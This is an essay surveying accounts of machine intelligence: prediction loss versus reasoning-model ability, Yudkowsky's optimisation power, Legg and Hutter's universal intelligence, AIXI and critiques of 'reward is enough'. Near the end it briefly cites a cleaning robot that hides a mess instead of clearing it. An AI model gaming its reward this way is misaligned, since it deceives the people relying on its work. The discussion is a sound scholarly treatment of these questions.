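Language models were improving quickly well before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which learn through rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year.

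*nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that the 2024 speed-up was confined to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. It suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale training on rewards, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems that help with its research, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

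When OpenAI's loss started to fall faster, broad measures of ability stayed on their existing trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If this is right, ability depends partly on how well a model uses a longer answer, which the loss of its base model doesn't measure.

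### The same loss with different abilities

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but objects that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, when the model trains on rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the models he compared, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The last column is added here.

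| Model | Loss | Capability score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | no |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | no |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | yes |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The gaps are smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The choice of index makes little difference to the OpenAI comparison, since Epoch AI's own scores for o1 and o3 are about 143 and 147.

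These figures are a serious problem for treating loss as a measure of a finished model's intelligence. The loss given for o1 is that of its base model. Huang and colleagues left finished models out of their study because later training makes them unsuited to predicting arbitrary text. If we judged intelligence strictly by prediction, the finished o1 could therefore rank below its own base model, although it solves far more problems.

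The same table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. When two models have had similar later training, the better predictor tends to be more able, as Huang and colleagues found. Kaplan accepts that loss can be used to compare the ability of such models.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, however, because o1 also spends more time on each question. A person who has an hour for a puzzle will do better than an equally intelligent person who has ten seconds. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. But extra time helps only those who know how to use it, and if o1 learned from rewards to check its work and abandon bad approaches, most people would count that as a gain in intelligence.

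### Separating loss from everything else

Kaplan chose a few comparisons to make a point, while Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the size of the effect across many models. He used reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, so he could measure the loss of their base models himself. He included every such model with a score on Epoch AI's index and an available base model, except one too large for his computers. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

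He then looked for the formula of this kind that best fitted their scores:

score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

In the formula, *b* is the gain from a lower loss among models of the same date, and *c* is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores, which doesn't mean that loss alone explains 90% of ability.

Ivanov estimates that models with equally good base predictors improved by 6.9 points a year (*c*). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so *c* is 52% of their rate, with a wide 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result also holds for closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

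His design addresses both objections to OpenAI's measurements. He adjusted for differences in how models split text, and he measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The result hardly changed with the choice of mixture. This supports using code as a test, at least for a broad index of ability, although individual datasets agreed with one another less well than the mixtures did.

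The design can't establish causation. In the formula, the release date stands for whatever else improved over those 18 months, including training on rewards. A larger model usually predicts text better, but its size may also help it solve problems in ways that have little to do with predicting text. In Ivanov's regression, both effects would be counted as effects of loss. A cleaner experiment would take base models of the same size but different losses, give them identical training on rewards, and compare the results.

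Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss on ordinary English is infinite. It could still excel at any task that doesn't require a Z. No developer would build this model, but Kaplan makes the similar, practical point that a company could change its loss figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test.

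### Predicting orbits without gravity

Good prediction can also come with poor understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million sequences of orbital motion. It learned to predict the paths of planets accurately.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, which explains the planets' paths, by training it further to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, that force depends on the masses of the bodies and the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should have learned the new task easily. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed with the portion of the data the researchers examined. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules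 of thumb instead of Newton's mechanics.

This result counts against the premise that good prediction requires a model of causes. Kepler could describe the planets' orbits before Newton explained them, and the network seems to have similarly learned to predict without finding Newton's explanation. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which also learn from physics textbooks.

A defender of the prediction account can reply that the prediction test was too narrow. Newton's law also applies to comets, tides and falling apples, and a network that had learned it should predict unfamiliar cases better than one that had learned a collection of rules of thumb. Poor understanding would show up as a high loss on those cases. This is a good reply, but anyone who measures understanding this way must choose test cases that the rules of thumb get wrong, which requires some idea of what there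 is to understand.

### Whether rewards add ability or draw it out

Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests a defence against Kaplan's examples. O1's extra ability may already have been present in its base model, and training on rewards only brought it out. This is worth taking seriously because rewards can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a base model never gets a problem right, its attempts at that problem give the training nothing to reinforce.

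Xuyang and colleagues give a small example of how a model can score low on a test despite having already gained the ability from prediction. Some of their base models knew how to program but often wrote placeholders or left out the code. On one test, a model called StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers with no usable code. After brief further training, it gave only one such answer. The training used fewer than 5,000 examples, chosen to teach the format without adding knowledge, and no rewards. Several weak models also moved closer to the scores that their compression predicted.

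It is harder to extend this to everything that training with rewards achieves. After one round of training, the model makes attempts that the base model would hardly ever have made, and the next round builds on the best of those. Dog breeders likewise can choose only among the puppies that are born, yet over many generations their choices helped turn wolves into chihuahuas. It would be odd to say that the wolf already contained the chihuahua, or that the base model already had every ability the trained model ends up with.

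Counting attempts makes the question more precise. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has raised the probability of success by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits. When the number of bits is small, it is fair to say that training drew out an ability the base model already had. This description becomes meaningless when the number is large enough, because even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts.

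A defender of the claim that intelligence is prediction could also say that training with rewards improves a different kind of prediction. On this view, o1 is no better than GPT-4o at predicting what people write, but it is better at predicting which line of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. That may be true, and it would make o1's gains consistent with the claim. But the defender could then no longer use loss on ordinary text to measure intelligence, and having that measure is the account's main practical attraction.

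Even if training on rewards adds nothing new, loss would still be an incomplete measure of ability, because two models can learn the same things from prediction but differ in how well they use them. Pachocki may be right that the intelligence of language models comes from prediction, but someone choosing between GPT-4o and o1 could not tell from their losses which was more able.

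## Intelligence as optimisation, measured by the rarity of the outcome

The optimisation account judges a system by what it brings about. In 1890 the American psychologist William James described how people tell goal-directed behaviour from mere mechanism. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo can vary his path without limit to reach the same end, while the filings' path is fixed.

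James used this test to recognise minds in general, but even a headless frog can seem to pass it. Physiologists of his time put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left one. Some of them concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, and James left open whether they were right. If Romeo and a frog's spinal cord both pass, the test needs to measure degrees of intelligence. Yudkowsky's version of the account does this by measuring how rare the achieved outcome is.

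### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car, let alone one as good as the Corolla. Better cars are possible, but the designers still had to find an extremely rare arrangement. To measure how rare, one counts all the possible outcomes and then counts those that the goal ranks at least as high as the one achieved:

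optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a driver on her way to the airport passes ten junctions and can turn left or right at each. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, which she ranks by how soon they get her there. If she takes the best one, her score is log₂(1,024 ÷ 1), or 10 bits. The second-best route scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 bit, and the worst scores zero. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

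Because the formula uses only a ranking, it can score agents with different goals, but it doesn't measure how much an agent gains. A discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) includes a problem in which half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. One bit of optimisation is enough to get one of these, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Yet one bit is also enough to correctly set the two-way switch that Yudkowsky imagines in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which decides whether the world is saved or destroyed.

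A single high score may also be luck. If the driver tosses a coin at every junction, she will take the best route about once in 1,024 trips and score 10 bits, but her average over many trips will be about 1.4 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post therefore proposed defining an optimiser's power as its expected score, and using the original formula only for what it achieved on a particular occasion.

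The formula also needs a goal, and choosing one after the outcome is known can inflate the score. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence of heads and tails. If the goal was to produce exactly that sequence, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires a goal to shorten the description of what happens, even after counting the length of the goal itself. Describing the coin's supposed goal takes as many bits as describing the tosses, so it saves nothing. The goal of winning at chess does help to describe Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An opponent who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win, which restates James's fixed end and variable path in terms of prediction.

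### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky doesn't equate intelligence with optimisation power. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements.

A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that without a requirement of efficiency, the most intelligent procedure would usually be exhaustive search, because a program that tries every option is certain to find the best one. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A summary of his post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also mentions the alternative of dividing by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. The research group Dovetail uses "optimization power" to mean the amount of optimisation per unit of time.

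The economist Robin Hanson, who was arguing with Yudkowsky, objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* illustrates the problem with two minds. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but their achievements are very different. Blind guessing needs twice as many guesses for each extra bit, so a 40-bit target takes about a trillion guesses. If each guess takes one operation, the 40-bit mind has done no better than guessing. An 80-bit target takes about a trillion trillion guesses, but the 80-bit mind needed only two trillion operations.

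Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This would leave many pairs unranked. Hanson preferred a production function, which economists use to show how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky replied that this works best when the inputs are interchangeable, like hours of computing time. Someone who draws on a thousand memories to write an essay has no obvious way to say how many units of memory they used.

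Requiring breadth excludes systems like Deep Blue, which, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes, can't apply its ability to unrelated problems. But it doesn't exclude every false positive. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about many outcomes that Einstein can't, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. His power is broad, since money helps with almost any goal. He looks unintelligent only if the money is counted as a resource, which is a good reason to keep the efficiency requirement even though nobody knows how to calculate efficiency. Breadth is also hard to measure, because someone must decide how much each domain counts. Legg and Hutter's formula is one attempt to do so.

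Yudkowsky thought the existing definition closest to his own was that of the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who called intelligence "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that seems immense to observers beforehand. "Rapidly" corresponds to his "efficient", but they don't require success in more than one domain. They also refer to the size of the space, not the rarity of solutions. A beach has billions of grains of sand, but anyone who needs a grain can find one immediately. Yudkowsky's formula handles this case better because it compares the number of good solutions with the size of the space. Lenat and Feigenbaum are more open about the role of the observer, which Yudkowsky's formula leaves implicit in the phrase "all possible outcomes".

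### Bottle caps, thermostats and rivers

A bottle cap seems to produce a rare outcome by keeping water in a bottle, because the water could be in far more places outside the bottle than inside it. Yet hardly anyone would say that the cap optimises. The AI researcher Daniel Filan published this objection in 2018 and credited the example to fellow researcher Abram Demski. Yudkowsky has an answer to this. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal to explain it, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description. Likewise, one can describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape.

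Filan anticipated this answer and added a harder example. His liver is too complicated to describe briefly, and he could not earn anything without it. It therefore makes his bank balance much higher, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimising that balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to what happens inside a system, not only to its effects.

In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, they replace it in the morning. A program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate also qualifies, because it still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. Billiard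 balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

Flint argues that Filan's question about the liver has no answer. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system. Asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

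A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition only weakly, because it recovers from a push but stops at a barrier, as James's filings stop at the card. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together cope with more kinds of disturbance. A thermostat falls somewhere between. It can keep a room warm when someone opens a window. But if someone puts a hot lamp next to it, it turns the heating off and the room goes cold, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would move the lamp.

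In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Aiming at the Target*, a reader asked for a definition of optimisation that includes human minds, Deep Blue and evolution but excludes water running downhill. Someone replied that water would show evidence of optimisation if it avoided local minima (low places that are not the lowest) and made its way to the lowest point on Earth. Real water stays in the first hollow it can't flow out of. *Defining optimization* instead accepts that any system that settles into a stable set of states is an optimiser, and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

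That is reasonable as long as optimisation and intelligence remain separate ideas. Even a metal bar fits Flint's definition, because its temperature evens out wherever someone heats it. Robustness to disturbance distinguishes systems that reach an end reliably from those that reach it by luck, but a reliable system need not be intelligent. A defender of Yudkowsky's full definition can accept that rivers and thermostats optimise a little, because each reaches only one kind of end and so would score almost nothing for breadth.

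### How to count outcomes

The driver's 10 bits came from treating all 1,024 routes as equally likely. Suppose instead that signs point to the airport and an ordinary motorist has a 90% chance of following each one correctly. The chance of taking the best route is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the same trip counts as only 1.5 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicit by including a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. This can remove credit for things that would have happened anyway, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow gets no bits when it does. But the result still depends on the default, and reasonable people can choose different ones. Yudkowsky observed that people tend to start from what any human would find obvious. He thought this was one reason people in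 2008 said AI had made no progress, since the machines of the time often failed to find even the obvious solutions.

The size of the space causes a similar problem. One of Yudkowsky's critics gave the example of compressing the human genome. Searching among programs of up to ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching among those of up to one, because the extra programs are all too long to be of interest. Yet the larger space has about 2⁷²′⁰⁰⁰′⁰⁰⁰′⁰⁰⁰ times as many programs, so finding the same short program scores 72 billion bits more.

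Some comparisons don't depend on how outcomes are counted. If two drivers have the same goal and one takes a better route, every outcome at least as good as hers is also at least as good as the other driver's, so her score can't be lower. But the method of counting affects how far ahead she is, and can determine whether she scores higher than a chess player. Yudkowsky wanted a number partly to compare agents with different goals, so the objection is most serious for the comparisons where his measure would be most useful.

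### A rare string from a trivial program

The puzzle of printing ten million bits with no two neighbours different is a problem for the formula even if everyone agrees on how to count, because a trivial program scores 9,999,999 bits. The commenter who raised it in 2008 compared it with a travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If only two strings of the same length encoded an acceptable route, finding one would also score 9,999,999 bits, although it could take an enormous amount of computation.

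Yudkowsky replied that the work on the easy task lay in inventing the program, and that readers do this without noticing. He distinguished optimisation power from what he called impressiveness. If people can see an obvious program that solves many problems, all the solutions together impress them no more than writing the program would. Deep Blue has to look for good moves in every game, even though its programmers had to do their work only once.

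He also challenged the commenters with the example of checkers, for which researchers had recently produced a program that provably plays correctly from the usual starting position. He rejected the idea that an easy procedure can't be optimisation, because it would imply that playing checkers no longer involves optimisation. He called the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. This seems right, since proving that the program's moves are correct doesn't change how good they are.

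Yudkowsky's reply correctly places the work in finding the algorithm, but it also changes what one has to measure. In his exchange with Hanson, he accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others, and said he usually dealt with this by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. For the easy task, suppose a 40-bit program prints zeros until it reaches the required length. Someone who chose each bit of a program by tossing a coin would have a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of writing it. By this measure, the task takes about 40 bits rather than 9,999,999.

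The travelling salesman problem also has a short program, which tries every route, but with enough cities it wouldn't finish in the lifetime of the universe. Solving the problem in practice requires a fast program, which may be much harder to find. So we can see the difference between the two tasks only by looking at the available methods and how long they take.

This brings the optimisation account much closer to the method account. Yudkowsky treats the search for an algorithm as more optimisation, this time over a space of programs, which may or may not make the method account redundant. Either way, a rare outcome is weak evidence that the system producing it is intelligent, because someone else may have found the method the system uses.

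### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people use "optimisation" for two different activities. In selection, a process produces candidates, tests them and keeps the best. For example, an engineer can simulate a thousand wing shapes and keep one. In control, a system guides a single course of events, and each decision affects what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight to reach its target. *Control vs Selection* describes a selection version of the missile's task, in which a device can teleport someone to any point in space and back, as many times as they need to find the target.

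Yudkowsky's formula suits selection better. The engineer has an explicit set of wing shapes, and anyone can compare the chosen one with a random draw from that set. The missile takes only one path, so scoring it requires judging which other paths it could have taken and what an unguided missile would have done. The driver scored either 10 bits or 1.5 depending on the same kinds of judgement.

How much a system searches is a poor guide to how well it controls anything, because a good enough rule makes searching unnecessary. The owner of a hot tub could compare thousands of heating schedules, but none would work much better than turning the heater on when the water is too cold and off when it is too hot.

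Demski admits that the line between selection and control isn't sharp. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can try them all, which looks like selection, but Demski classes this as control because the gambler has to pay for every pull, so each one counts. A chess program controls the game, since it can't take back a move, but it selects each move by examining many continuations. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best method people have for building powerful controllers.

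*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) draws a related distinction between searching among real things and searching a representation of them. Natural selection tests actual organisms, whereas a chess program tests moves in its own representation of the board. A system that searches a representation can score very differently there than in the world. A navigation program with an outdated map might pick the best of a million mapped routes to the airport and send the driver to a bridge that no longer exists. It would score about 20 bits for selection on the map and perhaps none for getting her to the airport. The only way to close that gap is to improve the map so that it better predicts what the driver will find on the road.

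## Intelligence as success across many environments

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that covers many domains but had no rule for how much each domain should count. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had summed up their collection of definitions of intelligence as achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and the paper turned that summary into a formula.

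### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

An *agent* here is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An *environment* is any rule a computer can run that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins 18% of the time and guessing two wins 81%. An agent that keeps count of the heads and adapts its guesses can do well in both games.

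V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to fix how much early rewards count relative to later ones. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and the weighting then depends on the environment.

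K(μ) is the environment's description length. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose description is 20 bits longer than another's has about a millionth of the weight.

Simple environments count for more partly because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and an agent that expects simple patterns will usually do better under Legg and Hutter's weights.

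The word "usually" is needed because an intelligent choice can still fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note for each of the first 12, so an intelligent player learns to keep saying yes. On the 13th, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, so the formula uses expected reward over many environments instead of the result of one game.

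Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they concede that some learning algorithms might outscore us. That result would fit poorly with Carnap's test of similarity.

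### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI weighs and discards programs as Solomonoff induction does, but treats each one as a possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has observed. In the 10-bit program's world, the left button gives a reward of 0.4 and the right gives nothing. In the 12-bit program's world, the left button gives nothing and the right gives 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8. Counting only the next reward, the left button is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the right is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it discards the shorter program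 and presses right.

AIXI also plans further ahead, so it explores when it expects the information to increase its reward later. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that AIXI earns the highest average reward over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more, but not the highest in every environment. A specialist can beat it in the environment the specialist was built for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because Google's driving system starts with knowledge of our world and AIXI starts with none.

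No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, since no program can compute description length. AIXI also considers only computable environments. Because AIXI is not computable itself, none of these environments can contain it or a rival of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with others like them.

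### How the choice of language can change the winner

Description length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less for a predictor as data accumulate, but it can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent under Legg and Hutter's measure.

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y, and two agents, A and B. In the first language, X takes 2 bits to describe and Y takes 3. In the second, the lengths are swapped.

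| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight in first language | Weight in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the first language, A scores 1/4 × 1.0 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.275 and B scores 0.250. In the second, A scores 0.175 and B scores 0.3125, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that such reversals were possible, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an AIXI built with one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

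Their proof takes any rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and constructs a language that favours a world where everything is normal while the agent follows the rule, but all rewards stop forever the first time the agent breaks it. Suppose AIXI starts out giving this world a probability of 99%. Breaking the rule can then earn it at most about 0.01 on average, so it obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. Until AIXI breaks the rule, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so AIXI never finds evidence against it and the probability stays at 99%.

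This can make AIXI fail even at prediction. For example, a game might reward each correctly predicted bit, and a rule of behaviour might get only every third bit right. An AIXI that expects a penalty for breaking this rule will do worse than tossing a coin, even though it contains an ideal predictor.

An ordinary predictor doesn't have this problem. A forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of what she predicted, so experience eventually corrects a bad starting assumption, whereas an agent finds out only what its own actions lead to. The language can still matter a lot to predictors that only approximate the ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a guarantee for such predictors. If the two languages' description lengths differ by up to *c* bits, the effect of the approximation error can grow by a factor of about 4^*c*, which is about a million when *c* is 10.

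When two drivers had the same goal, the one who took the better route never scored lower, however one counted the outcomes. Here, no ranking of one agent above another holds in every language. If one agent gets more reward than another in some environment, Leike and Hutter can construct a different environment that rewards the second agent for exactly what it does and gives the first one less. The second agent will then score higher in any language that gives this environment enough weight.

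### Attempts at repair

An obvious remedy is to allow only natural languages, meaning ones that nobody has rigged, but it is hard to say which those are. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random between languages, with a move being more likely if the translator between them was short. He hoped the process would settle into a stable pattern that he could use to identify the natural languages, but no such pattern exists.

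Another idea is to require short translators to and from some reference language. But we would still have to choose the reference language, and the requirement may not exclude the bad cases. With the 99% threat, programs from the original language need only about seven extra bits to run in the rigged one. The translator in the other direction is also short if the rule of behaviour is as simple as "do nothing".

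People could also agree on a language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes this for prediction, where it keeps the constants small. For Legg and Hutter's measure, an agreement would make everyone's scores comparable. But unlike a change from metres to feet, a change of language can reverse which of two agents scores higher, so the agreement would also have to settle how agents rank.

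In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) offer a partial repair by adding punishments (negative rewards). They choose languages that give equal weight to each environment and its mirror image, in which every reward becomes an equal punishment and every punishment an equal reward. An agent that ignores rewards gains in one exactly what it loses in the other, so it scores zero. This prevents an agent that does nothing from ranking near the top. It doesn't settle how to rank agents that respond to rewards, because more than one language can have this symmetry.

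Others have tried to repair AIXI instead of the measure. An agent called BayesExp adds extra exploration, and whatever the language, its average performance over time approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions it calculates are very likely to be disastrous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap, because the best possible performance from inside the trap may be terrible.

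Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the problem is more fundamental. What a program does depends on whatever interprets it, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask how intelligent the software is by itself. He would replace simplicity, which depends on how a rule is written, with what he calls weakness. Of the rules that fit past examples, a learner should prefer the one that leaves open the most possibilities. Bennett proves that this is the best choice if all tasks are equally likely and the system's vocabulary is fixed. Those are large assumptions, and his result depends on them much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of language.

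Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now say that their use of the score is "not literal". They use it to think about what happens as the range of tasks grows. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could give more weight to tasks of human interest. This is sensible, but it gives up the hope of a measure independent of human concerns.

### Is reward enough?

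Legg and Hutter used rewards because they are a simple way to give any machine a goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) went much further, proposing in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that seeks only food still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them. Legg and Hutter average over many environments, whereas Silver and colleagues expect a single rich environment to demand many abilities. They also suggest that an agent could acquire most of these abilities by trial and error, and that this could be a route to artificial general intelligence.

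A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the claim is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its defenders repeat it without specific evidence. The first part of the claim is vague, because any behaviour maximises some reward. A stone, for example, maximises a reward for staying put. The second part is more definite, because a learner in a rich environment either acquires the abilities or doesn't.

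In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) compares the claim to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a person who always pursues gain. These resemblances don't make the claim false, but the comparison with behaviourism reveals a gap, because we can know that rewards shaped a skill without knowing what the learner learned.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the assumption that a single number can express what an agent should pursue. Silver and colleagues say that such a number can represent, for example, a weighted combination of several objectives, but a weighted combination can't always express the desired trade-off. Suppose a delivery robot has three options: fast and dangerous, which scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety; slow and safe, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety; and moderate, which scores 0.4 for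 each. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate option always gets 0.4 and one of the extremes always gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights favours moderation. A designer could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward. That is still a single number, so the example doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, but the designer has to know which trade-off is wanted before training begins.

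Rewards can also go wrong in practice. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of clearing it up, and adds that some goals can't be expressed as rewards of the usual kind. For instance, someone might want a robot to turn the same way in two rooms, but not mind which way. If the reward depends only on the current room and the current turn, left and right must be equally good in each room, so the robot gets the same reward if it turns left in one and right in the other. Legg and Hutter's environments avoid this particular problem because their rewards can depend on everything that has happened.

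Chen raises a difficulty about where the reward comes from. If it is external, like food or money, the definition favours selfish and short-sighted behaviour. If it is internal, as when a generous person rewards herself, the definition can explain almost anything, but nobody can measure the reward directly.

Even if Silver and colleagues are right about how to produce intelligence, it doesn't follow that intelligence *is* success at gaining reward. Exercise may be enough to make someone strong, but strength isn't the same as exercise, since a strong person is still strong while resting.

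### Intelligence without success

A brilliant person can fail because she has a weak will. She knows exactly how to finish her thesis and explains the plan to a friend with the same problem, but then watches television for a year. The friend follows the plan and graduates. Judged by results, the friend is more intelligent, but most people would say the plan showed the intelligence of the person who made it.

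Saying that she simply prefers television is a weak defence of the optimisation account. She may regret every evening she spends watching it, and in Legg and Hutter's framework her preferences make no difference, because the reward comes from the environment. A better defence is that their measure covers all environments, including those where the only thing to do is give advice. She would do well in those, so her weak will would lower her score without reducing it to nothing. But a measure of intelligence arguably shouldn't count weakness of will at all.

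Legg and Hutter allow that an agent could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing a goal. They set this aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. Neither reason applies to her, since anyone can ask for her advice and benefit from it.

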